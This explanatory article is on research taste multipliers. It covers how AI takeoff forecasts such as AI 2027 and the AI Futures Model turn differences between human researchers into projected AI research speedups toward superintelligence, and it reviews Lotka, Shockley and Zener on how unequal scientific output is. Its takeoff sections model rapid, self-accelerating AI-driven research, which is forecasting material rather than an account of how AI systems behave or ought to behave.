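# Differences in human research productivity as evidence for AI research taste multipliers

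## What a research taste multiplier is

Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them, as distinct from skill at carrying them out. A taste multiplier compares two researchers' taste by how many times more progress one makes than the other with the same experiment budget. The idea comes up mostly in forecasts of AI takeoff, the period in which AI systems take over AI research and progress may speed up as a result. Some forecasters assume that the best human researchers have several times the taste of ordinary ones, and that AI could match the best and then pass them. Until recently, they had to estimate the size of the human gap by judgement because nobody had measured taste directly.

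### Two researchers, one budget

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests AI systems' taste against that of human experts, gives an example of a problem that reveals taste. A researcher receives about 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of raw web text in nine languages, ranging from 1.47 billion in Mandarin to 12 million in Zulu, and must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The training program is fixed, apart from a few settings. The score measures how well the trained model predicts clean text, with every language counting equally. Each experiment consists of selecting the text, training the model once and scoring it.

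Suppose two people take this on with the same computer and the same AI agent to write their code. The first needs forty experiments to reach a certain score and the second needs ten. If the runs are equally long, the second has used a quarter of the compute and has a taste multiplier of 4 relative to the first. Perhaps the second saw immediately that the scarce Zulu text had to be reused, while the first kept chasing improvements that were only chance. The strongest experts Jaffe and Sherburn tested used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied from run to run, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that.

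Their test is structured like this invented case. The person or AI system being tested proposes experiments and reads the reports, while one fixed coding agent does all the programming. Computing is limited to 40 hours on one graphics processor. A person or system that reaches an expert's score with half the compute is counted as having twice the expert's taste.

That definition leaves open whether "twice the taste" means the same result with half the compute or twice the result with the same compute. The two agree only where progress rises in proportion to compute. In Jaffe and Sherburn's illustration, an AI system reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours instead of 40, a multiplier of 2. After 40 hours, it has improved on a naive solution by only 1.5 times as much as the expert did, because later hours bring less progress than early ones. The multiplier also describes a saving in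 time. With one processor running one experiment after another, a multiplier of 2 means finishing in half the time on the same machine. It does not mean finishing in the same time on half as many machines, because a larger cluster adds experiments to each round without adding rounds in which to learn.

*TasteVal* leaves out the choice of problem, which many people would call the most important part of taste. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) come closer to testing it with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, where the task is to pick the one that experienced researchers prefer. They estimate that experienced researchers get 77% of the pairs right. Experts evidently differ about what is worth doing, and a test scored by agreement with them cannot give credit for better judgment than theirs. Estimating a multiplier requires comparing taste with research results.

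### Why forecasters care about it

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a companion to the AI 2027 scenario, divides AI research into implementation (coding, running and monitoring experiments) and selection (thinking of experiments, ranking them and interpreting the results). Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to master implementation first, because examples of code are plentiful and a program is easier to grade than a choice of experiment.

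Things have gone roughly in that order. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, AI agents in the company's research organisation did 3.1 working days of work for every working day of human labour, and the number of experiments per experimenter was at a record high. People still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

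Faster coding does not speed up research in proportion. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that making coding about a hundred times faster would produce a far smaller overall gain, because someone must still wait for each experiment to run, discuss the result and decide what to try next. The scarce resource is then experiment compute, the computing power a laboratory uses to test ideas rather than to train or serve its main models. OpenAI also names compute as a limit on progress that may tighten as other limits ease. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the successor to the 2025 forecast, better coding has diminishing returns once experiment compute runs short, and faster progress has to come mainly from getting more out of each experiment.

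Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from faster coding, does not cap the gain from choosing better experiments. If coding takes half of a project's time, even instant coding can at most double the pace. A laboratory that picks experiments five times as valuable makes five times the progress, even if its programmers work no faster. The arithmetic is sound, though it assumes that such experiments exist and that somebody can recognise them beforehand.

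Hiring more researchers may not make up for a lack of research taste. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) illustrates this with a laboratory that can run ten large experiments at once. A star researcher draws insights from three of them, and a merely very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they all arrive at the same two insights. The argument depends on this last assumption, which may be too strong. Researchers with different backgrounds would presumably find somewhat different things, so hiring more of them would make up for part of the missing taste.

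Companies may face the same trade. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers whether laboratories with little compute can out-think those with more, and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek's algorithmic inventions as signs of great research taste. But if a rival with more compute benefits equally from the same invention, the gap between the two companies stays the same.

### Measuring the spread

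Forecasts depend on how research taste varies across a whole group, not only on how two people compare. Describing that variation requires a few statistical terms.

The top-to-median ratio used below is the taste of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile divided by the taste of the median researcher. If a thousand researchers are ranked by taste, the median researcher is the one in the middle, and the 99.9th percentile is the level that 99.9% of them fall below, so only one researcher is above it.

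The standard deviation measures how far people typically are from the average. Many quantities, such as adult height, roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. In a normal distribution, how rare a value is depends on how many standard deviations it is from the average. About one person in six is more than one standard deviation above the average, one in 44 is more than two above, and one in a thousand is more than 3.09 above.

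Research ability seems to draw on several skills that multiply, so it probably does not follow a bell curve. Someone 1.5 times as good as a colleague at each of finding problems, designing tests and reading results would be about 3.4 times as good overall (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). Epoch AI notes that skills that combine in this way produce a lognormal distribution, in which a few people are far above the rest. Taking the logarithm turns multiplication into addition, and sums of many separate factors tend towards a bell curve, so the logarithm of taste follows a bell curve even though the distribution of taste itself is lopsided.

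The log spread, written σ, is the standard deviation of that natural logarithm. A person z standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale has e^(σz) times the median taste. Since the 99.9th percentile lies 3.09 standard deviations up, the ratio and the spread convert into each other:

σ = ln(ratio) / 3.09, and ratio = e^(3.09σ)

The AI Futures Model's ratio of 3.7 has a natural logarithm of 1.31, and dividing that by 3.09 gives a σ of about 0.42. Conversely, a σ of 1.0 gives a ratio of e^3.09, or about 22. The table shows the ratios that these two values of σ imply at lower percentiles.

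| Share of researchers above this level | Taste relative to the median, σ = 0.42 | Taste relative to the median, σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| One in 2 (the median) | 1 | 1 |
| One in 6 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| One in 44 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| One in 1,000 | 3.7 | 22 |

Because σ is in an exponent, modest errors in it become large errors in the ratio. Doubling σ squares the ratio, so 3.7 becomes nearly 14. The divisor also depends on who counts as "top". If a ratio of 3.7 described the 99th percentile, which is only 2.33 standard deviations up, σ would be 0.56.

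The conversion holds only for a lognormal, and some quantities have a heavier tail. In a power law, the share of people above a level falls as a fixed power of that level. With a power of 2, each doubling of the level cuts the number of people above it to a quarter, at any level in the tail. In a lognormal, each doubling cuts the number by a larger fraction than the last. With σ at 1.0, about one person in 94 exceeds ten times the median, one in 730 exceeds twenty times, and one in 8,900 exceeds forty times, so the first doubling cuts the number by seven-eighths and the second by eleven-twelfths. The two distributions can be hard to tell apart in data on a few hundred researchers. They diverge among very rare researchers, the group a forecaster has to consider when estimating how good a researcher could be.

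### The comparison group

A ratio is also hard to interpret without knowing which group's median it uses. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the best researchers at a leading AI company have about three times the taste of that company's median researcher. They guess that this median researcher has at least three times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly ten times. The best researchers would then have about 9 to 30 times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. A comparison with the median of the whole population would be meaningless, since most people could not do AI research at all.

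Hiring changes the shape of the taste distribution as well as its median. Suppose taste in a profession is lognormal with a σ of 1.0, and a company hires only from the top tenth. The company's median employee is at the profession's 95th percentile and has 5.2 times the profession's median taste. Its one-in-a-thousand employee is one in ten thousand in the profession and has about 41 times the profession's median taste. The ratio of one-in-a-thousand to median taste is about 8 within the company, compared with 22 in the profession. Converting the company's ratio to σ would give 0.67, which underestimates the profession's spread by a third.

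The same cutoff skews the distribution of taste within the imagined company, even on a logarithmic scale. The weakest employee has about 70% as much taste as the median employee, and the strongest has eight times as much as the median. Real companies don't sort applicants this cleanly, but Kokotajlo and Lifland see a similar pattern in salaries, where the gap between the lowest and the median is much smaller than the gap between the median and the highest. They attribute this to a hiring cutoff, but for lack of time their forecast leaves the cutoff out and assumes that taste is lognormally distributed among the company's staff.

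Tests of AI systems have the same problem. Jaffe and Sherburn compare each system with the best of at least two expert attempts at a task, by people who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. A multiplier of 1 therefore means matching the best of a small number of specialists. Compared with weaker specialists, the same AI systems would all have appeared to have better taste.

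### What the evidence has to settle

Forecasting AI research from human evidence requires answering three questions, and the easiest is how widely human researchers differ in taste. In the worked cases above, the best human has 3.7 or 22 times the median's taste. These ratios describe very different professions, and the difference grows when forecasters extrapolate to AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a "superintelligent AI researcher" as one whose lead over a company's best human is twice, in logarithmic terms, the best human's lead over the median, which amounts to squaring the human ratio. Such an AI would have about 14 times the best human's taste if the human ratio is 3.7, and nearly 500 times if it is 22.

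A scientist may have ten times a colleague's citations because of better judgement, or because of more luck, money or assistants, or an early success that brought all of these. A taste multiplier should include only the part of the difference that comes from judgement, because copying a researcher's judgement into software would not reproduce the other advantages.

The hardest question is whether differences among people are evidence about abilities that no person has. Data on human researchers end at the best human, so any estimate beyond that point depends on an assumption about how research productivity continues to rise with skill. Kokotajlo and Lifland believe there is very large room for improvement above the best humans, at least a thousandfold in selecting experiments alone, because returns to skill do not seem to diminish sharply near the top of the human range and humans are unlikely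 to be at the limits of intelligence.

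## How takeoff models turn human differences into AI speedups

Both 2025 takeoff models use the gap between ordinary and top human researchers to measure AI ability. In the AI 2027 forecast, the gap multiplies research speed each time AI reaches the next capability level. In the AI Futures Model, it affects the exponent of a growth equation and so helps determine whether progress speeds up or slows down once AI does all the research.

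### From 25 to 2,000

Kokotajlo and Lifland give each AI milestone an AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than it would with human researchers alone. With a multiplier of 25, AI software improves as much in two weeks as it would in roughly a year with human researchers alone.

Their chain starts with a superhuman coder, an AI that programs as well as the company's best engineer but much faster and in many copies. They put its multiplier at 5. Humans still choose most of the experiments at this stage, and the gain comes largely from wasting less compute and moving it quickly to the most urgent project.

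The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which equals the company's best human at the whole job, works 30 times as fast and runs in 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers. One of the routes to its multiplier goes like this:

1. Speed up every researcher 30 times. Each now has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of work, which cuts hourly progress to about 22% of normal, so the company moves about 7 times as fast.
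2. Add the extra copies. Thirty times the labour on the same compute gives perhaps another factor of 3.
3. Make everyone as good as the best researcher, for a factor of 2.5.
4. Subtract something for the blind spots of a workforce made up of near-identical copies. This roughly halves the total, leaving 26.

Human differences enter at the third step. In a small survey of AI company researchers, the median answer was that a company staffed entirely at the level of its best people would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed at the level of its median person. A real company already employs some of its best people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland credit the SAR with half of that gap in log terms, which is a factor of 2.5 (the square root of 6.25).

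A second estimate, based on five researchers' guesses about the effect of many fast copies of existing staff, is 24. A third multiplies a longer list of separate gains to get 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland set aside because it felt too high. They settled on 25, noting that the first two estimates agreed surprisingly well. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since both estimates include the same factor of 2.5 for raising everyone to the level of the best.

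Above the SAR, the chain depends almost entirely on human differences. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is two more median-to-best jumps up. Kokotajlo and Lifland set each jump at 3.25, the survey's figure for taste alone, because engineering would no longer be scarce by then. Squaring 3.25 gives about 10, and multiplying that by the SAR's 25x speedup gives 250x for the SIAR. If they had squared 6.25, which includes engineering skill, the result would have been nearly 1,000x.

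The last step leads to artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far better than the best human at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and Lifland judge this step to be about 1.25 times as large as the step from SAR to SIAR, which would multiply progress by 10^1.25, or about 18. They cut this to 8 because they expect returns to research effort to fall, so their multiplier for ASI is 8 times 250, or 2,000.

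| Milestone | AI R&D progress multiplier | Years to the next milestone, humans only | Years to the next milestone, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 (15% chance of none) | 0.3 |
| SAR | 25 | 19 | 0.3 |
| SIAR | 250 | 95 | 0.16 |
| ASI | 2,000 | – | – |

The third column also depends on the human distribution. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that the world will have done about 10 years' worth of research, at the 2025 pace, when AI matches a company's median researcher, and that humans alone would need 5 more years to reach a SAR. One median-to-best jump therefore requires multiplying the total research done by 1.5. Two more jumps at the same ratio raise the total from 15 years' worth to nearly 34, which adds about 19 years' worth. If the multiplier climbs smoothly from 25 to 250 along the way, that research takes about 0.3 years.

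If taste beyond the best human instead brought no further speed, the multiplier would stay at 25 after the SAR. The 19 and 95 human years would then take about four and a half calendar years in total, compared with less than six months in the forecast. These medians are also extremely uncertain, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the last step runs from 2.4 to a million human years.

The chain assumes that progress rises in proportion to the value of the experiments chosen. It also assumes that a bigger jump makes research faster without making the next milestone harder to reach, because Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the distance AI must travel in jumps. If the best researchers had 5 times the median's taste, a SIAR's multiplier would be 625 and the human-only time would still be 19 years. With a jump of 2, the multiplier would be 100.

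That would make sense if small differences in underlying ability produced large differences in results, since AI could then cross the human range quickly and gain a great deal. But if the best researchers get better results because they are much further ahead in ability, AI would presumably need longer to catch up.

### Taste as part of a growth equation

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* replaces the chain of separate multipliers with equations that a computer solves step by step through time. Better software makes AI a better researcher, and better AI researchers improve the software. The central quantity is effective compute, E, which is training compute C multiplied by software efficiency S:

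E = C × S

If a company doubles its training compute, or finds methods that need only half as much compute for the same result, its effective compute doubles.

The model places AI on the lognormal scale of human taste, with its top-to-median ratio of 3.7. Each doubling of effective compute moves AI up by a constant number of human standard deviations, called the taste slope. The model's developers estimated the slope from how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on various other measures. The AI's position, z, then gives its taste by the same formula as for a human researcher:

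T = e^(σz)

Because z rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of effective compute and T is exponential in z, each doubling multiplies taste by the same factor. This trend continues past the best human until taste nears an assumed limit.

Research effort is taste times experiment throughput, X, which combines coding labour with experiment compute:

X = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is experiment compute and L is coding labour, both adjusted for diminishing returns, and α is the weight on compute. The median estimate of ρ is −0.155. A negative ρ makes the two inputs complements, so if compute is fixed, even unlimited coding labour raises throughput only to a ceiling. The developers are very unsure how high that ceiling is, and their 90% interval for the pace of research with unlimited coding runs from 2 to 201 times the starting pace.

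Experiment compute also has diminishing returns. Even if it were the only constraint, ten times as much would give about 4.5 times the throughput (10^0.65). Taste is outside the brackets, so ten times the taste gives ten times the research effort. Jaffe and Sherburn use a slightly different measure, which treats taste as a multiplier on experiment compute itself.

The last equation turns effort into better software:

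dS/dt = S^(1−β) × T × X

The left side is the rate at which software efficiency improves. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, constant effort would improve software by the same percentage every year. With β above zero, that percentage falls as software gets better.

### When better taste is enough

A taste-only singularity is the case in which better AI taste alone makes each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last. To find the condition for it, hold training compute and experiment throughput constant, and ignore any limit on taste. Effective compute then rises only through better software. Let m be the number of doublings of taste that AI gains per doubling of effective compute, so that taste is proportional to S^m. Dividing the last equation by S gives the percentage growth rate of software:

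growth rate = S^(−β) × T × X, which is proportional to S^(m−β)

If m is larger than β, meaning that AI gains taste faster than ideas get harder to find, the growth rate rises as software improves. If m is smaller than β, growth slows down.

At the median values of β and m, software improves a little more slowly after each doubling of its efficiency. A footnote in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* uses 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m. Each doubling then makes AI's taste about 19% better (2^0.248), but keeping up the same growth rate would take 24% more research effort (2^0.315).

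The shortfall looks larger when measured in doublings of research speed, as the developers measure it. Doubling AI's taste takes 1/m, or about four, doublings of software efficiency, and growth slows a little during each of them. The length of one doubling of research speed relative to the one before is

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

and for the median values b is 1.2. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes a little over seven and the third nearly nine.

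The AI 2027 forecast had implied a b of 0.64 to 0.78. At 0.7, a six-month doubling is followed by one of about four months and then one of about three. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would fit into 20 months, and only the limits of intelligence would stop them.

The developers attribute most of this slowdown to a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. A lower estimate of the best human researchers was not the cause, since the newer ratio, 3.7, is slightly higher than the 3.25 in the older forecast.

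*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* describes the same condition in words. An automated researcher starts out as good as the top human experts, and AI research doubles its taste, then doubles it again. If the second doubling takes less time than the first, a singularity in taste follows for as long as those conditions last. The argument for expecting large gains is that taste reduces the need for experiments. A researcher with enough taste could work out the next design from experiments that other people have already run.

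One reader of the AI Futures Model objected that taste is not a general ability of this kind, because researchers acquire it by running experiments and it loses value as the field moves to problems where old rules of thumb no longer apply. In the model, taste depends only on effective compute and never loses value. If the objection is right, faster progress would also make taste go out of date faster, and m would fall just when it had to stay high for a singularity to occur.

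### What a wider human spread would change

The taste slope gives AI's climb in human standard deviations, and σ determines how much taste increases with each standard deviation. Since σ is ln(top-to-median ratio) / 3.09, m is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio. The published equations can be used to calculate how other ratios would change the median case, with everything else fixed and limits ignored.

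| Top-to-median ratio | σ | m | Length of each doubling of research speed relative to the last (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 2.6 |
| 3.25 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 1.3 |
| 3.7 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| 5.2 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.8 |
| 22 | 1.0 | 0.59 | 0.7 |

The median case produces a taste-only singularity if the ratio rises from 3.7 to about 5.2. This requires m to rise from 0.248 to 0.315, a factor of 1.27, so the logarithm of the ratio has to rise by the same factor. Raising 3.7 to the power 1.27 gives 5.27, and starting from the rounded figure of 20% longer doublings gives 5.22.

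It is hard to imagine a survey precise enough to distinguish a ratio of 5.2 from one of 3.7. With a ratio of 2, each doubling would take more than two and a half times as long as the last, and improvements in taste alone would soon stall. The effect depends only on the logarithm of the ratio, so large ratios matter less than one might expect. For human differences alone to produce a b of 0.7, the best researchers would need about 30 times the median researcher's taste.

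The calculation changes the ratio but holds the taste slope fixed, which may be wrong. Like the AI 2027 chain, it assumes that AI climbs each human standard deviation at the same rate, however much taste that standard deviation is worth. The ratio and the slope must also describe the same group of people. Switching from one company's staff to the whole profession would raise the ratio, but it would also widen the standard deviations, so AI would climb fewer of them per doubling. The tipping point is therefore relevant to someone who thinks the model's developers misjudged the spread within their chosen group, but not to someone whose only objection is that the group should be broader.

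A taste slope 27% steeper or a β about a fifth lower would tip the median case just as easily. When the developers varied their inputs, the slope had an especially strong effect on the time from automated coding to ASI. Several other inputs, including the human ratio, could extend that time beyond six and a half years.

### Simulations and later revisions

The developers ran the model many times, drawing parameters from ranges instead of fixing them at their medians. In 38% of simulations, improvements in taste alone made successive doublings faster. In 17%, the acceleration was at least as strong as in the AI 2027 forecast, with b below 0.7.

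Takeoff can still be fast without a taste-only singularity, because compute keeps growing and better coding helps somewhat. With Lifland's parameters, the model gave a 26% chance of going from automated coding to ASI in under a year, and a 43% chance in under three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, largely to allow for AI speeding up chip development and the wider economy, which the model leaves out.

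In August 2026, Lifland raised the median estimate of the human ratio from 3.7 to 4 and the taste slope from 2.1 to 2.3, after seeing early results from P-Zero Research's test of research taste. Brendan Halstead, another of the model's developers, chose a ratio of 4.35 and a slope of 2.69. Kokotajlo kept a ratio of 4 and a slope of 3.

Assuming that December's m used a slope of 2.1, Lifland's new ratio alone would reduce b in the December equations from 1.2 to about 1.15, and the new slope would reduce it further to 1.07. Halstead's ratio and slope give about 0.92 and Kokotajlo's give 0.89, both on the accelerating side. With the old slope, neither of their ratios would have been enough to put b on that side. The three forecasters nearly agree about human researchers, but differ more about how fast AI moves up the human scale. They may also differ about β, which this comparison holds at its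 December value.

The same update made very fast takeoffs less likely for a reason unrelated to taste. In the earlier model, a company benefited from better training methods immediately. The new version includes the time it takes to train another AI system with them.

By November, AI seemed to be speeding up progress more than the model had forecast. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo, who had made the most aggressive of their August forecasts, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by then.

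The main calculation uses the existing ranges for all parameters, including the taste parameters, and discards simulations that do not match METR's estimate. In the median surviving simulation, AI reaches the taste of a median AI company researcher in September 2026, compared with May 2030 under Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings. The median arrival date for a SAR in the surviving simulations is February 2027. A simpler extrapolation of AI's taste, with no further acceleration from automation, gives July or September 2027, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in the parameters.

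A faster pace in 2026 could come from a steeper taste slope, more useful coding or several other parts of the model. Filtering on the overall pace cannot separate these explanations, so this result does not confirm the human ratio. Lifland and colleagues looked for parameter and modelling changes that would explain their error but reached no strong conclusion.

### Models without a human ratio

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, forecasts accelerating AI research without starting from differences between researchers. It uses nearly the same growth law as the AI Futures Model. In Davidson and Houlden's model, better software supplies more cognitive labour, and they estimate the effect from past trends in research inputs and software efficiency. They then adjust for compute bottlenecks and for AI becoming smarter. Their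 key parameter, r, plays the same role as m/β in the AI Futures Model, and progress accelerates when r exceeds 1.

Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and give about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after full automation, at least at first. The corresponding median in the AI Futures Model of December 2025 is 0.79 (0.248 divided by 0.315). Davidson and Houlden's model, which does not use the spread among human researchers, is therefore more favourable to acceleration. Evidence that the best researchers are only slightly better than the median would weaken the case for a taste-only singularity, but most of Forethought's argument would still hold.

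The AI Futures Model's developers prefer taste because they expect it to drive most of any software explosion. They also object that Davidson and Houlden measure every gain in extra parallel workers, a unit they find less natural than research quality. That is a fair point about what limits research when compute is scarce. However, researchers can estimate software efficiency from past AI systems, while estimates of the human taste ratio in 2025 rested only on small surveys and judgement.

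METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) goes further and treats taste and software engineering as a single skill, partly because METR distrusts models with many parameters. METR objects that one parameter of the AI Futures Model, which sets whether AI's progress to longer coding tasks speeds up, could by itself move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Combining the skills avoids guessing how much better the best researchers are, but the resulting model cannot show what happens when AI writes excellent code and still chooses mediocre experiments.

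## How unequal scientific output is

The takeoff models' ratio of 3.7 to 4 comes from small surveys and judgement. Records of scientific output, such as papers, patents and citations, go back a hundred years. These counts cannot give a taste multiplier directly, because output depends on more than taste, but they do show the size of the differences that taste might help explain.

### Lotka's law

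In 1926, the mathematician Alfred Lotka counted authors in the 1907–1916 index of *Chemical Abstracts*, a journal that summarised chemistry research. He included only surnames beginning with A or B, and credited each joint paper only to its senior author. *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (Bensman and Smolinsky, 2016) reconstructs the full data, in which 6,891 chemists wrote 22,934 papers. Of these chemists, 58% wrote just one paper, and the most prolific wrote 346.

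Lotka noticed that the number of authors with n papers is roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and 4 with five. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to 1.645, so authors with one paper make up 1/1.645, or 61%, of the total, and the median author has one paper.

Under Lotka's law, the share of authors with at least n papers is close to 0.61/n when n is large. That share falls to one in a thousand when n is about 600. The median author has one paper, so the law implies a top-to-median ratio of about 600. That ratio corresponds to a log spread (σ) of 2.07, nearly five times the AI Futures Model's 0.42.

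Lotka's law predicts more extremely prolific scientists than any real group contains. Under the law, about seven of Lotka's chemists should have had more than 600 papers, or more than one a week for ten years. The actual record was 346, nearly three a month, held by the Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden. Lotka doubted that such totals were one person's work, since his method ignored junior co-authors. The law also has no finite average, because extremely prolific authors, though rare, would add enough papers to push the average up without limit, whereas Lotka's chemists averaged 3.3 papers each.

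His second data set came from a chronology of physics up to 1900 that listed only outstanding contributions and named 1,325 physicists. The number of physicists with n entries again fell almost exactly as 1/n². No physicist had more than 48 entries, so even over that whole period, and counting only outstanding work, the ratio cannot have been higher than 48.

### Where the curve bends

When Lotka fitted his law, he left out every chemist with more than 30 papers because there were too few of them to give steady numbers, although their papers made up 17% of the total. He then drew a straight line through the remaining points on a graph with logarithmic scales. Bensman and Smolinsky object that modern statisticians consider this method unreliable, and that leaving out the most prolific chemists removes the data that best distinguish a power law from other curves.

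Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, went back to the full chemistry data and compared a pure power law with one that bends downwards:

share of authors with n papers ∝ e^(−0.0173n) / n^1.815

The exponential term barely matters for ordinary authors. It reduces the number of people with 10 papers by 16%, the number with 100 papers by 82%, and the number with 346 papers by more than 99%. The curve with the cutoff fits far better, though Smolinsky warns that with nearly 7,000 authors even a small difference in fit looks statistically decisive. This curve puts the 99.9th percentile at about 90 papers, so the ratio for the same chemists is 90 instead of 600.

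The exponent matters as much as the cutoff. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (Ahmad, Batcha and Jahina, 2019) reviews later studies and lists exponents of 3.5 for information science and 4 for library science. One study of computer science found an exponent of 3, and another argued that it was 2 after all if the set of journals was large enough. An exponent of 3 implies a ratio of about 20, and an exponent of 4 a ratio of 7. Researchers have also disagreed about whether the original law holds in particular fields. *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Coile, 1977) corrected earlier tests that had supported the law in the humanities and in map librarianship, and found that it failed in both.

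All of these ratios divide by the median author's output, which is a problem because an index of authors leaves out everyone who published nothing. The median is one paper largely because one is the minimum. If the index had included every trained chemist, the median might have been zero and the ratio infinite. A laboratory is a better source of data because its staff list also covers people who published nothing.

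### Shockley's laboratories

In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), William Shockley counted publications by professional staff at government, industrial and university laboratories. He found that some researchers published at least fifty times as fast as others, and noted that people differ much less in simple tasks such as running a mile.

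At the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, 161 staff members published 258 papers in four years. More than a third of the staff published nothing, and a small minority wrote most of the papers. Shockley also counted papers at Brookhaven National Laboratory, this time splitting the credit for joint papers, and found a similar distribution.

Shockley found that the logarithm of the publication rate approximately followed a bell curve, so the rate itself was lognormal. He explained this with a list of what it takes to publish a paper:

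1. thinking of a good problem
2. working on it
3. recognising a worthwhile result
4. deciding when to stop and write it up
5. writing adequately
6. profiting from criticism
7. having the determination to submit the paper
8. persisting with the changes a journal asks for

If output is the product of all eight factors, someone who is 50% better than a colleague on each will publish about 25 times as much (1.5^8 = 25.6), so a large gap in output doesn't require a large difference in any one factor.

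Only some of these abilities are research taste. The clearest cases are thinking of a problem, recognising a result and knowing when to stop. A 50% advantage in each of those three gives a factor of 3.4, and the remaining factor of 7.6 comes from execution, writing and persistence. Shockley chose 50% as an illustration, not a measurement, so the closeness of 3.4 to the AI Futures Model's ratio is a coincidence. But the example shows how a large difference in papers can accompany a modest difference in taste.

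Another of Shockley's models concerns how many ideas a person can keep in mind at once. If an invention requires combining four ideas, someone who can hold only four has one possible combination to consider, someone who can hold six has 15, and someone who can hold eight has 70. In this example, doubling a single mental capacity multiplies the chances of an invention by 70, whereas in the eight-skill model a researcher has to be better at many things.

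Multiplying many factors together tends to produce a lognormal distribution, even when the factors are things like assistants, equipment and free time. So the lognormal pattern alone doesn't establish Shockley's view that it pointed to a fairly fundamental mental attribute.

Shockley also compared output with salaries, and found that a researcher had to produce 30% to 50% more to earn 10% more. At that rate, someone on twice a colleague's salary would publish between 7 and 19 times as much. He blamed low maximum salaries for the difficulty government laboratories had in keeping their most creative people. His figures suggest that salaries greatly understate differences in output, at least where employers set pay as these laboratories did.

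### A laboratory with a ceiling

The physicist Clarence Zener reanalysed Shockley's data in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (1968) and arrived at a different curve. Like Shockley, he assumes that output is a product of independent factors, but he gives each factor a maximum. A person's score on each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and that maximum, so with n factors the highest possible output is 2^n times the average.

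A model with three factors fitted the Los Alamos data well. The average there was 1.6 papers in four years, so the model's ceiling was about 13 papers. Zener was especially pleased with the number three, because he had told students for years that research requires curiosity, ability to learn and intellectual vigour. But the fit doesn't show that these are the three factors, since three others would have fitted equally well.

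The three-factor formula gives a top-to-median ratio of 12, equivalent to a σ of 0.80. Shockley's fifty-fold gap implies a similar ratio, about 13, if it is the gap between the 1st and 99th percentiles of a lognormal distribution. In that distribution, the researcher who publishes 25 times as much as the median would be rarer than one in 10,000.

Chance must account for some of this spread, since the count covers only four years. With an average of 1.6 papers per person, about a fifth of the staff would have published nothing even if all 161 had been equally productive and papers had arrived at random.

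In *Statistical Theories of Success*, Zener (1970) applied the same formula to Lotka's chemists. The lognormal and the power law both fitted low and moderate output but predicted more very prolific authors than there were. With eight factors, the formula with ceilings fitted the whole range. It predicts about 83 papers beyond the first for the one-in-a-thousand chemist, close to the 90 from the power law with a cutoff.

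The number of factors rose with the variety of people in the group, from three for the staff of one laboratory to seven for members of a professional society of clinical chemists and eight for all the chemists in an index. Under the formula, going from three factors to seven raises the top-to-median ratio from 12 to about 170. Zener reports a suggestion that the four additional factors were features of the workplace, such as time for research, facilities, technical help and stimulating colleagues. If so, most of the extra inequality across a whole profession comes from where people work, and a ratio measured across the profession would greatly overstate differences in ability.

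### Patents inside companies

Much company research never appears in journals, so patents better reflect what industrial laboratories try to produce. Narin and Breitzman (1995), in *Inventive productivity*, found that patents per inventor within company laboratories follow much the same pattern Lotka found for papers per author, with many inventors holding one patent and a few holding a great many. Ernst, Leptien and Vitt (2000), in *Inventors are not alike*, also found that a small group of inventors accounted for much of the patenting in industrial firms.

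These studies make it harder to attribute the whole skew to differences between institutions, because colleagues in one firm share an employer, a patent department and roughly the same facilities. But some colleagues may still get better projects or more assistants, and a team leader may be named on patents that other people did most of the work for.

Converting such a pattern into a ratio requires knowing the maximum output. If patents followed an inverse-square curve, the one-in-a-thousand inventor would have about 47 patents in a firm where nobody had more than 50, and about 20 where nobody had more than 20. The ratio is therefore close to the highest patent count in the firm. It also leaves out researchers with no patents, who may well be the majority.

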